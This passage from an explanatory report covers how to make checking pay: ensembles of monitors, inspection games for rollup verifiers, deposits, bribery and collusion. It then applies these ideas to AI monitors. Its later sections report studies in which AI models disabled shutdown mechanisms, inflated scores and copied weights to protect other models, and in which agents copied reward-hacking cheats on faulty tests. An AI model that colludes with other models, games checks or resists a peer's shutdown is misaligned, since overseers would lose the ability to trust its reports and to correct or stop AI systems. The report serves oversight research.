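The rate of joint misses is at least the share of pairs in which the monitors all accept both contradictory claims. Suppose two monitors examine 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the contradictions show a joint miss rate of at least 6 percent. The other 4 misses go undetected because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one looks like a correct verdict.

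How much the check reveals depends heavily on the models. After correcting for a tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' answers. When they used probes trained on both claims of each pair, the figure was as low as 5 percent on one dataset. Training a monitor to be consistent therefore makes this check less useful without necessarily making the monitor more accurate.

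For code review, a designer could ask a monitor about the same change twice, once with "Is this safe?" and once with "Is this dangerous?". The same answer to both questions would be a reason to look more closely. The check takes one extra query per monitor and can show that an ensemble has a problem, but consistent answers are weak evidence that it has none.

### Deciding how many monitors to run

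Each extra monitor also adds false alarms. The table compares this increase with the reduction in missed faults, for monitors that each independently miss 10 percent of faults and wrongly flag 1 percent of clean actions. The last column is based on the earlier example, in which 1 percent of faults are invisible to every monitor.

| Monitors | Clean actions flagged | All-miss rate, independent errors | All-miss rate, 1% of faults invisible |
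|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 0.0000001% | 1.000% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, each added monitor cuts the misses by a factor of ten, which may well justify the extra reviews. But nearly all the benefit comes from the first three monitors if they all share a blind spot. Going from three to nine then adds about 5,700 reviews for every 100,000 clean actions, or about 470 hours at five minutes each, and catches fewer than one more fault in every thousand.

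False alarms can be correlated too, which reduces the number of actions sent to review. If all nine monitors flagged the same odd-looking but harmless actions, only 1 percent would go to review. False alarms were common in Zhou's experiment, however. After training, the three-judge panel rejected about 36 percent of right answers while still accepting 55 percent of wrong ones. A proposer rewarded by that panel would gain only 0.09 points on average by being right rather than wrong.

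Designers can cut false alarms by making each monitor less sensitive, but the monitors would then miss more faults. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1 percent, each of nine independent monitors could flag only about 0.11 percent of clean actions. If each monitor flagged 1 percent of clean actions, requiring two flags instead of one would reduce the combined rate to 0.34 percent. But a fault that only one monitor notices would then go through, so the scheme would need two honest challengers.

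The best way to choose the number of monitors is to run all the candidates on the same set of known faults and record which faults each one misses. The designer can then calculate how often every monitor in a group misses the same fault, averaged over all possible pairs, all trios and so on. If this average stops falling after three monitors, the money for a fourth of the same kind is better spent on a different kind of check, such as running tests or asking a specialist.

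Confirming a very low all-miss rate takes many known faults. By the same arithmetic as for testing a judge, the ensemble must catch about 3,000 in a row before the designer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Confirming the rate of 1 in 19,683 from the earlier example of nine independent checkers would take about 59,000 consecutive catches.

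## Setting deposits and rewards so that checking pays

Even a monitor that could catch every fault is useless if nobody runs it. Most checks find nothing, yet many schemes pay a checker only when it catches a fault. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) defends this on the grounds that every false claim offers somebody a profitable challenge, so a rational proposer tells the truth. The problem is the verifier's dilemma. If all proposers tell the truth, checkers never get paid, so they stop checking and lying becomes profitable again. A poster on an Ethereum research forum made the same point in *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, arguing that there would be no police if they were paid per crime solved.

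### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. One side decides whether to cheat, the other decides whether to check, and neither knows what the other has chosen. The theory grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

The earlier provider gains G = $1,000,000 from an undetected false result and loses a deposit of D = $100,000 if caught. One checker can check the result at a cost of c = $10. Suppose a check always reveals fraud, a caught provider gains nothing, and its whole deposit goes to the checker.

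Neither side can settle into a fixed habit. If the checker always checks, the provider stays honest and the checker wastes $10 each time. If the checker never checks, the provider always cheats, which makes checking very profitable. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, with probabilities that leave neither anything to gain by changing.

Let q be the probability of a check. Cheating breaks even when its average gain, (1 − q)G, equals its average loss, qD. This gives

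q = G/(G + D) = 1,000,000/1,100,000, or about 91 percent.

Let f be the probability of fraud. Checking breaks even when the average prize, fD, equals the cost, c. This gives

f = c/D = 10/100,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Fraud goes undetected when the provider cheats and the checker doesn't look, which has probability f(1 − q) = c/(G + D), or about 9 in a million. A provider that posts a result every hour will attempt fraud about every 14 months and succeed about every twelve and a half years.

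The client loses $9 per result on average, slightly less than the cost of one check. A client that can afford an occasional loss of $1,000,000 may accept this. The guarantee is poor if one failure would be ruinous, or if the harm is much greater than the cheat's gain.

Doubling the deposit to $200,000 reduces undetected fraud only from 9.1 to 8.3 in a million. It halves the attempts, but the checker checks only 83 percent of the time. Halving the cost of a check halves both the attempts and the undetected frauds. Raising the amount at stake to $10 million cuts undetected fraud to about 1 in a million, because the checker has to check more often to deter the provider. But each undetected fraud now costs ten times as much, so the average loss rises slightly, to $9.90.

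These figures describe an equilibrium and are not a forecast. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, points out that a player in such an equilibrium is indifferent between its options, yet must choose them with exactly the right probabilities. If the checker looked only 90 percent of the time, its average income would not change at first, but the provider would gain by cheating every time.

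### Why a second checker may not help

Suppose a second checker joins, and the two split the deposit if both catch the fraud. The chance that at least one of them checks is still 91 percent. If it were higher, the provider would stop cheating and neither checker would earn anything, and if it were lower, the provider would always cheat and both would want to check every time. Each checker therefore checks only 70 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.30² = 0.91.

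Fraud becomes more common because each checker expects a smaller prize. A checker who finds a fraud has a 70 percent chance of sharing the prize, so the expected reward is about $65,000 instead of $100,000. Checking then breaks even only when about 1.5 results in 10,000 are false. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

| Checkers | Each one checks | At least one checks | Frauds per 10,000 results | Undetected frauds per million | At least one checks if one is offline |
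|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 1.0 | 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% | 1.5 | 14 | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 91% | 1.8 | 17 | 80% |
| 9 | 23% | 91% | 2.3 | 21 | 88% |

As the number of checkers grows, the fraud rate levels off at about 2.6 in 10,000. Nine checkers make fraud much less likely to succeed if they all examine every result, as in the earlier calculation with independent errors, but not if they can leave the work to one another.

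Mamageishvili and Felten of Offchain Labs, the company behind the Arbitrum rollup, proved the general result in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023). In their example, a check costs $1, a thief could take $1 billion, the proposer's deposit is $1 million, and each checker has $100,000 of its own to lose. Increasing the number of checkers from one to twelve leaves the chance that at least one of them checks at 99.9 percent, but raises the chance of a false claim from 0.9 to 5.3 in a million. They advise using as few checkers as possible, though more than one may be needed in case some go offline.

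The result depends on what checkers can lose, and it assumes that they decide at the same time, have equal costs, care only about money and all check equally often. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, found other equilibria in which some checkers never check. With two checkers, for example, one can check 91 percent of the time while the other does nothing. A check by the idle one would bring in only about $5.50 on average and cost $10, so it has no reason to start. Fraud then stays at 1 in 10,000. But the checkers need a way to decide who checks, and if the active one goes offline, nobody is checking.

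Liu and Zeng recommend adding checkers, the opposite of Mamageishvili and Felten's advice. Both might be right, depending on the size of the penalty. In Liu and Zeng's model, checkers who approved a false result lose money when somebody else exposes it. Mamageishvili and Felten assume that this penalty is small. If it is more than half the proposer's deposit, a second checker makes fraud rarer in the example. With a penalty of $100,000, fraud falls to about 0.7 in 10,000.

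### What counts as secure

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, calls a rollup secure only if honest behaviour is the only stable outcome and involves no randomising. Rollups meet this standard if checking is free, but fail it if checking has any cost, however small. The standard is strict, since a rollup with one undetected fraud in a billion results fails it just as one with frequent fraud does. Landis adds that the dilemma had not yet caused trouble in practice, because the large rollups had not opened the proposer's role to outsiders.

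*On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms* (Li, 2023) uses a similar model but assumes that an attacker who gets caught pays the penalty and keeps the gain. The penalty must therefore exceed the gain, or attacking pays even when detection is certain. The provider in the example would keep $1,000,000 and lose $100,000, so it would cheat every time. Li's assumption is too harsh for a ledger entry that a ruling can cancel, but it fits a leaked secret. Before setting a deposit, a designer needs to know whether a ruling can undo the harm the scheme is meant to prevent.

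### Proposers that challenge themselves

A proposer can win back its own deposit, which would otherwise go to an honest checker, by challenging itself under a second identity. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that the proposer can wait until an honest checker objects, then file its own challenge and make sure it finishes first.

A proposer without a second account can auction the right to win. It promises the highest bidder that the bidder's dispute will finish first, and puts up money to back the promise. Challengers who lose the auction will get nothing, so each is willing to bid nearly the full prize. Suppose nine challengers value the $100,000 prize at between $99,000 and $100,000, depending on their costs. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, Lee's formulas give the winner an average profit of $100 and the proposer an average loss of $200.

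This removes the incentive to check. If there is a fraud to find, each of the nine challengers has a one-in-nine chance of earning $100, or about $11 on average. A $10 check would therefore pay only if about nine in ten results were false. Raising the reward or attracting more challengers makes the problem worse, because stronger bidding returns more of the deposit to the proposer.

Lee proposes holding the prize in escrow until every dispute over the result has ended, then paying it out under fixed rules, such as to the earliest valid challenger. Alternatively, challengers can first submit a hash of their decision and reveal the decision later, so that nobody can copy an objection after seeing it. Both changes make it harder to overtake an honest challenger at the last moment. Neither stops a proposer from being the first to challenge its own fraud, since it knows about the fraud before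 anyone else.

Destroying part of the deposit limits this trick. If the scheme destroys half, the proposer loses at least $50,000 whoever wins. But the prize for an honest checker also halves, which doubles the rate of fraud at which a lone checker breaks even, to 2 in 10,000. Lee reports that in March 2025 Arbitrum's documentation guaranteed the winner only 1 percent of the confiscated deposit, though Arbitrum's governing body could award more. At 1 percent, the prize in the example would be $1,000, and the checker would break even only if 1 result in 100 were false.

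### One winner or several

In a later analysis, Lee and colleagues asked whether a reward rule can guarantee both that honest challengers don't lose money when there is a fraud and that the proposer and its allies lose at least a set share of the deposit.

Paying only one winner fails if challengers can buy their place in the order. If the proposer sells priority, its allies can outbid everyone because their payments return to the group. If an independent operator sells it, competition drives the winner's profit towards zero, so the winner can't recover the cost of checking. If the order is random, paying one winner can work, but the reward has to grow with the number of challengers, since each pays for a check and only one is rewarded. If a check costs $10 and a dispute costs $1,000, the reward must be at least $1,090 for nine challengers and $11,000 for a thousand.

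Lee and colleagues get better results by paying every valid challenger an equal share of the deposit and burning the rest, so nobody gains by finishing first. Suppose the deposit is $100,000, four of nine challengers work for the proposer, and the designer wants the proposer and its allies to lose at least $60,000 in total. The scheme can pay out up to 90 percent of the deposit, or $10,000 per challenger. The four allies then recover $40,000, leaving the group with a $60,000 loss.

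The guarantee assumes that fewer than half the challengers are allies of the proposer. If the proposer in the example could add 91 accounts of its own to nine honest challengers, it would recover about $82,000 and leave each honest challenger $900. Each account needs a deposit, but the proposer gets those deposits back when its challenges succeed. The burned 10 percent is the only loss it can't avoid.

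Equal shares also become expensive in large groups, because every challenger must recover its own dispute costs. A thousand challengers with costs of $1,010 each would need more than $1 million in total. Lee and colleagues say the required deposit can depend on the number of colluders alone, but their formula applies only when colluders make up more than a certain share of the group, so the deposit still has to grow with the group.

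Even when these conditions hold, the rule protects honest challengers only if there is fraud. They still lose what they spend on checking whenever the result is correct, so the rule doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

The most direct remedy is to pay for checking itself, but only when there is evidence that the checker did the work. Under a flat fee, a lazy checker could report "no fault" every time and keep the money.

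Mamageishvili and Felten propose requiring reports at random. Whether a checker must report depends on a number computed from its secret key and the correct result. A checker that has not computed the result can't tell whether it has to report, and it loses its deposit if it gets this wrong. Suppose each checker has to report on 1 percent of results and receives $1,000 each time. Ignoring the small cost of reporting, that averages $10 per result, which just covers the cost of checking.

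In the example, paying a single checker costs $10 per result. Without a paid checker, undetected fraud costs the client $9 on average, so paying is not worth it for a client who cares only about the average. If each undetected fraud did $10 million of harm while earning the provider $1 million, the average loss without payment would be $91, and paying $10 would be well worth it.

Rana, Bala, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Diligence*, built a similar system in which paid checkers, called watchtowers, compute a proof from the full record of a rollup's computation. Each proof depends on the watchtower's own key, so one watchtower can't submit another's. A lottery based on these proofs picks who gets paid, and watchtowers can earn a further reward by exposing a false proof. They ran the system on a test network, with ten operators watching two rollups. In their model, all watchtowers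 do the work, provided they don't collude.

In Wang and colleagues' scheme for AI inference, checkers must commit to the values they computed before learning which ones they must reveal. Checking tasks also look the same as ordinary requests to run the model, so a checker can't save effort by skipping only the checks.

Penalties can replace some of the payment. In *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025), the rollup occasionally picks a checker and demands two hashes that only someone who has computed the latest state should know. A checker that doesn't answer in time loses money. If each checker faces a test with probability t and the penalty is F, staying attentive pays when tF is at least c.

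Lee puts the cost of attentive checking at up to $600 a month, or 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, testing in 0.28 percent of periods is enough to make checking pay. That is about one test every two and a half days across the group, or one every 25 days for each checker. Checkers still need a regular fee, or they would leave rather than bear this cost. Every checker must also give the same two hashes, so a lazy one could get them from a friend. The personal proofs in Rana and colleagues' system are meant to prevent this.

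Landis suggests hiding rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a challenger would find by checking properly but not by objecting blindly. If the rewards at least cover the cost of checking, checking pays even when the proposer is honest. Submitting false results on purpose would have a similar effect, although somebody has to pay the deposits lost on them.

### Random audits

A scheme can also audit a random share of results itself instead of relying on profit-seeking checkers. Landis shows that a proposer then has no reason to cheat if the share is above G/(G + D). In the example, this threshold is the same 91 percent as before, but an auditor that has committed to this rate keeps checking even when it finds no fraud. Auditing slightly more than 91 percent of results costs just over $9 per result.

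Random audits save little over checking everything here because the deposit is so much smaller than the possible gain. Deterring fraud by auditing only 10 percent of results would require a $9 million deposit. Random audits are therefore most useful when proposers can deposit more than they could steal. The commitment to audit also has to survive budget cuts, since years of clean audits make the programme look like an easy saving.

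### Comparing checkers' reports

When nobody can establish the right answer, a scheme may still be able to reward checkers by comparing their reports. Economists call this peer prediction. The simplest version pays two checkers when they agree, but if fraud is rare, both can report "no fault" without checking and agree every time.

A better rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It pays K dollars if two checkers agree about the same result, and charges K dollars if one checker's report on that result matches the other's report on a different result. Two checkers who always say "no fault" earn nothing, while two who both look carefully earn 2f(1 − f)K on average, where f is the share of false results.

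For rare faults this is a tiny fraction of K. If 1 result in 10,000 is false, K must be about $50,000 to cover a $10 check. If half the results were false, $20 would be enough. Checkers should therefore report something harder to guess than a yes or no, such as a value from the middle of the computation. Even then, checkers are paid for agreeing with each other rather than for being correct, so two checkers running the same faulty program would both be paid.

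### Penalties for false objections

Without a penalty for failed objections, objecting blindly can pay better than checking. At the equilibrium rate of fraud, a blind objection to a random result wins the $100,000 deposit once in 10,000 attempts, or $10 on average, and the objector has no checking cost to subtract. A penalty slightly above $10 would remove this profit, although the loser should also pay for the judge's time and any delay.

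Some disputes need no penalty to discourage challengers from objecting without checking. Liu and Zeng note that a rollup challenger has to prove its case, which it can't do without running the computation. But when an official investigates every complaint, as with reports of cheating in a game, a lucky guess may be enough to collect the reward.

A large penalty may deter checkers who are right but not certain. If the prize is D and the penalty is P, objecting pays only if the chance of winning is above P/(D + P). With a prize of $100,000, that threshold is 9 percent for a penalty of $10,000, 50 percent for $100,000 and 90 percent for $900,000. The chance of winning also depends on how often the judge makes mistakes. A program that re-runs one step makes few, so even a heavy penalty should do little to deter an honest challenger. If human judges choose the true side 58 percent of the time,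 as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, then with the same prize, objecting becomes unprofitable above a penalty of about $138,000, even for someone who is certain of the fault.

Yao and colleagues require deposits from both the proposer and the challenger, and the loser forfeits its deposit. Committee members who settle disputes receive the same fee whatever the outcome, so they gain nothing by favouring one side, but the fee alone doesn't reward them for examining the dispute closely.

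Khalil, Hasan and Rahman argue in *OptiGame* that fear of penalties already keeps many checkers from challenging. They would give each proposer a reputation score based on its past behaviour to help checkers judge when a challenge is worthwhile. This should help against proposers that cheat often. But a proposer planning a single large fraud can build up a good score first, then cheat when checkers are paying least attention.

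### Altruists and people with something to lose

Some people check for reasons other than the reward. Landis mentions frequent users who want to be sure of their own transactions, and businesses that need the data anyway. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model because some checkers are altruistic or care about their reputation. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki extend the usual theory to groups that mix altruistic, self-interested and arbitrarily misbehaving participants.

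How much an altruist helps depends on how often they check. In the example, one who checks more than 91 percent of results makes fraud unprofitable, even if nobody else checks. If the altruist checks only half the results and claims no reward, the paid checker can cut its checking from 91 to 82 percent and the combined rate will still be 91 percent. Fraud stays as common as before, and the altruist has only saved the paid checker some work. A designer who relies on goodwill should therefore find at least one person or organisation that will check nearly everything.

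The forum post *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think* considers four groups that might check without being paid to: the rollup's token holders, application developers, altruists, and firms that offer fast withdrawals. It treats only the last group as a serious candidate. These firms pay users before the challenge window closes and collect the money later, so they may lose it if the result is false, even when another checker catches the fraud.

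If 1 result in 10,000 were false, a firm that had advanced $200,000 would avoid an average loss of $20 by spending $10 on a check. But if it always checked, fraud would stop, and the firm would no longer have a financial reason to check unless it were very averse to risk. The post also quotes Buterin's view that small rollups can rely on altruism, while larger ones need more explicit incentives. Larger rollups cost more to check, and there is more to steal from them.

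### When the checker is an AI model in training

Developers can give an AI model points instead of money, but some of the quantities in the inspection game then have no clear equivalent. The reward for catching a fault is the easiest to translate. The penalty for a false objection is also a number of points, and developers can make it as large as they like because a model can't go bankrupt.

The cost of checking is harder to translate, because the developer pays for the computing and thinking longer doesn't reduce the model's reward unless training penalises long answers. Suppose a monitor earns one point for each correct verdict, and 1 action in 10,000 is faulty. If it always says "no fault", it averages 0.9999 points. If it checks perfectly but loses 0.001 points per check for the extra length, it averages 0.999, so training will favour not checking. Without the length penalty, checking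 earns only 0.0001 points more per action, which is a very weak training signal.

A developer can change the share of faulty cases, which a rollup cannot do. If half the training cases are faulty, a monitor that always reports "no fault" averages only 0.5 points. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a training game that rewards the verifier for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. A perfect classifier gets the highest possible score whether or not the other players are honest, so the verifier can do well without catching anyone. Scoring verdicts this way requires known answers, at least in training.

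A deposit has no real counterpart in model training. It works because its owner already has the money and wants to keep it. A model in training owns nothing, and losing points only changes how it will behave later. Once training stops, penalties have no effect, and the model acts on the habits it has learned. A model also doesn't choose whether to take part, so rewards don't have to be high enough to keep checkers from leaving.

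The most important missing figure is G, the gain from undetected fraud. For a proposer in training, G is the reward for a wrong answer that the judge accepts. For a deployed agent that wants something its developers did not intend, nobody knows what success is worth to it (G) or what it would lose by being caught (D), so nobody can calculate how much checking would deter it.

An operator can still decide how much to check by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. If a review costs $10 and always catches a fault that would otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage, it is worth running whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 100,000. This rule works even if the agent doesn't fear losing anything, but the operator has to estimate how often the agent will misbehave.

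## Guarding against bribery and collusion among checkers

A checker who finds a fault can claim the reward that makes checking profitable, or take a bribe from the proposer to say nothing. The reward therefore determines how large the bribe must be, and the proposer can afford to bribe checkers as long as the fraud brings in more than the bribes cost.

### What silence costs

In one example, a provider gains $1,000,000 from a false result if nobody objects, and loses a $100,000 deposit, split equally among the objectors, if somebody does. If all the other checkers stay silent, the last one can win the full $100,000 by objecting, so it will not accept a smaller bribe. This is true of every checker, so bribing N of them costs at least N × $100,000. With nine checkers, the provider spends $900,000 and still makes $100,000, but with ten, the bribes cost as much as the fraud brings in.

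If a lone objector receives R and the fraud is worth G, bribery stops being profitable once there are G/R checkers. Destroying half the deposit, which is one remedy for proposers who challenge themselves, cuts R to $50,000 and raises the number of checkers needed from ten to twenty. If the objector receives only the 1 percent of the deposit that Arbitrum guaranteed the winner, a thousand checkers are needed.

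Bribery also weakens the case for having few checkers. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend small groups because members of a large one leave the work to each other, but bribing a lone checker in this example would take only a tenth of the gain from the fraud. A larger reward avoids this conflict between keeping the group small and preventing bribery. If the deposit were $1,000,000 and all of it went to the objector, bribing even one checker would use up the whole gain.

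Offering a bribe also gives the checker good reason to think the result is false. The provider therefore has to pay every checker it approaches, including those who would not otherwise have examined the result.

Distrust among the checkers raises the price further if the provider pays only when nobody objects. With nine checkers who each think every other one has a 1 percent chance of objecting, each bribe has to be about $104,000. At 10 percent, each has to be about $158,000, or $1.42 million for all nine. All these prices assume that the provider can't instead bribe whoever relays the objections.

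### What makes silence cheaper

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys how regulators fight cartels. It reports that collusion is easier when a few participants deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and face little threat from newcomers. A closed list of known checkers creates most of these conditions. With such a list, the provider knows whom to bribe and when it has bribed every checker.

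The list may also have fewer independent checkers than accounts. If three firms run ten accounts between them, the provider has to bribe only the three firms, because each firm can win the deposit only once. Buying their silence then costs $300,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Repeated dealings lower the bribe needed to keep a checker silent, because an objection ends the arrangement. Suppose the provider plans a series of frauds, and after each one there is a 90 percent chance of another. A checker who objects wins $100,000 once. One who stays silent for $10,000 each time can expect ten payments, which add up to the same amount. The bribes for each fraud cost a tenth as much, so the designer needs a hundred checkers instead of ten. Replacing checkers frequently reduces the number of payments each can expect. Regulatory agencies often rotate their staff so that no one grows too close to the firms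 they oversee.

Requiring collateral from the checkers can reduce the bribe needed to almost nothing. Suppose the provider stays honest until all nine checkers have signed an agreement to stay silent and put up $100,000 each, which they lose if they object. A checker who refuses to sign earns nothing, because there will be no fraud to report. A checker who signs and then objects also gains nothing, because the $100,000 reward only offsets the lost collateral. A bribe of a few hundred dollars is therefore enough to make it profitable to sign and stay silent, though a checker who knows what the fraud is worth may hold out for more.

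### Open entry, secrecy and leniency

If anyone may object, the provider never knows whether it has bribed every checker. Bribes also attract more checkers, since any newcomer can threaten to object. Idowu and colleagues give an example from the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided offering low-cost brands that would compete with their main ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands to keep their customers. Open entry works less well in oversight if outsiders lack the data or skill to check, and a company's internal AI monitors are a fixed group that outsiders can't join.

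Secret identities make it hard for the provider to find the checkers it needs to bribe. It could advertise for them, but then impostors could collect the money. Hiding the objection for as long as possible also helps. In an open auction, a cartel can see when a member breaks the agreement and punish it immediately, which is why competition experts often recommend sealed bids. Keeping objections sealed until the other checkers can no longer react would give a checker who objects the same protection.

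Competition authorities make silence risky by offering leniency to the first cartel member to confess and penalizing the others. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues say leniency creates a race to confess, because each member has to worry that another will confess first.

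Checkers face a similar risk if they also post deposits and lose them when a fraud they let through is exposed. Suppose each deposit is $100,000 and the chance of later exposure is 50 percent. Silence then costs a checker $50,000 on average, so the bribe has to rise to $150,000, and seven checkers are enough to make bribery unprofitable. However, a checker who has already taken a bribe would lose its deposit by confessing, which gives it a reason to keep hiding the fraud unless those who confess are treated leniently.

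Rewards for reporting collusion need limits because an agent may profit from collusion first and then report it for the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Breaking the Secret*, which presents a reporting scheme for groups of robots and vehicles. Idowu and colleagues would therefore give larger benefits to earlier reports. In the scheme for robots, a reporter puts up a deposit and loses it if the accusation is false. The reporter signs with a ring signature, which proves that a member of the group wrote the report without revealing which one.

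Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations and with physical robots, and the groups performed about as well as groups without collusion. But they assumed that the agents are rational and care about payoffs, and that the manager who receives the reports is honest. AI agents can also escape penalties more easily than truck makers can, because a developer can replace a penalised model with a nearly identical copy under a new name.

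### Contracts for and against collusion

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents three contracts, each meant to defeat the one before. A client gives the same job to two cloud providers and accepts the answer if they agree, but both could submit the same made-up answer. Suppose the client pays each provider $15, the job costs $10 to run, and each provider puts up a $50 deposit.

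Under the Prisoner's contract, a trusted third party settles any disagreement, and a cheating provider's deposit goes to the honest one. Two providers that make up the same answer earn $15 each. But if one of them secretly does the work, it earns its usual $5 plus the other's $50 deposit. Each provider does better by being honest, whatever the other does.

The providers can collude again by using a secret Colluder's contract. The provider that proposes this pays the other a bribe, and both put up collateral. If the collateral is $60, a provider that breaks the agreement gains $55 but loses $60, so both keep the agreement and cheat.

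The client can counter collusion with the Traitor's contract, which lets only one provider report it without being punished. That provider still submits the agreed false answer, so it doesn't lose the collateral it put up under the secret agreement. Because it also tells the client, it keeps its deposit and gets a reward if the other provider did cheat. Each provider expects the other to do this, so neither proposes colluding. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty is then the only equilibrium, under assumptions they consider moderate. Running each contract on Ethereum cost less than $1.

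Colluders could respond by agreeing that both lose their collateral if the client punishes either of them. The reward for reporting would then have to exceed the collateral, and the outcome would depend on which side could put up more money. Anonymity doesn't help when there are only two providers, because the punished provider knows who reported it.

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme that needs no third party able to redo the job. If the providers' answers match, each earns a modest fee. If the answers differ, the client narrows the dispute to a small step, much as in refereed delegation, and pays the winner far more. Honest computation is the only equilibrium, even if the providers can talk to each other. This no longer holds if they can make binding promises, for example to share the reward later, and the Colluder's contract is one such promise.

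Nobody can stop strangers from signing contracts on a public blockchain. A company that runs AI monitors has more control over them, because it can deny them money, contact with each other and memory of earlier cases.

### AI checkers that protect other models

AI models may stay silent even without a bribe. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter and colleagues, tested eight models from six developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked for a fictional company on a task that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. Nobody asked it to protect the other model, and it learned only how well the two had worked together before.

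*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, describes six scenarios:

- The model graded another AI agent's financial results, which were bad enough to require its shutdown.
- It scored 20 of another agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark.
- It did the same scoring with access to a settings file that could turn off the shutdown mechanism.
- It did the scoring once when it believed that people were monitoring it and once when it did not.
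- It moved files off a server that was about to close, under a rule that excluded the file containing the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- It deleted files from such a server, including those weights.

All eight models protected others to some degree. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the highest rates for Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when its earlier interactions with the other model had gone well. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97 percent of trials, and once changed a file's date so that the file would qualify for the move. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused such tasks and called them unethical. An operator can respond to an open refusal by finding another checker, but may not notice an inflated score because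 it looks like a legitimate result.

*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication favours the first explanation, because the four models tested protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI agent facing shutdown. This is somewhat reassuring if the fear is that AI systems will side with each other against people, but a model that protects both humans and AIs is still a bad monitor.

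The rates are uncertain. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model, possibly because Google had changed it. More reasoning raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT-5.2.

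Nobody knows the cause. The models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text or applying a rule against harm too broadly. Confusion about the instructions is less likely, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99 percent of the cases where it protected another model, its written reasoning included an acknowledgment that this conflicted with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

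A simple precaution is to hide from monitors whose work they are checking and what a bad verdict will lead to. Models protected partners more strongly when those partners had a good record, so removing the record should weaken the effect. This may not eliminate the effect, because the models also protected partners they had got on badly with.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that could report a fault may also join in cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task, so every agent was a potential challenger. In some experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted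 or rejected.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. If each of 16 agents independently had a 94 percent chance of cheating, all 16 would cheat about 37 percent of the time. If each had a 7 percent chance, this would practically never happen. An agent that doesn't cheat may still not report the fault.

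Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent.

One honest challenger can prevent much of the cheating by other agents, provided that it warns them before the system approves the bad work. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82 percent cheated when the record had labelled it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

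Loyalty to teammates explains these results poorly. When the cheat sent a message endorsing its own method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. Vaid offers two other explanations. The label may act as permission, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told only that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Agents can also see a working method in the record, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

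Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

Starting a new agent for each task seems to limit the spread of cheating. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid had planted the first cheat in most experiments.

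### Whether different AI systems would collude

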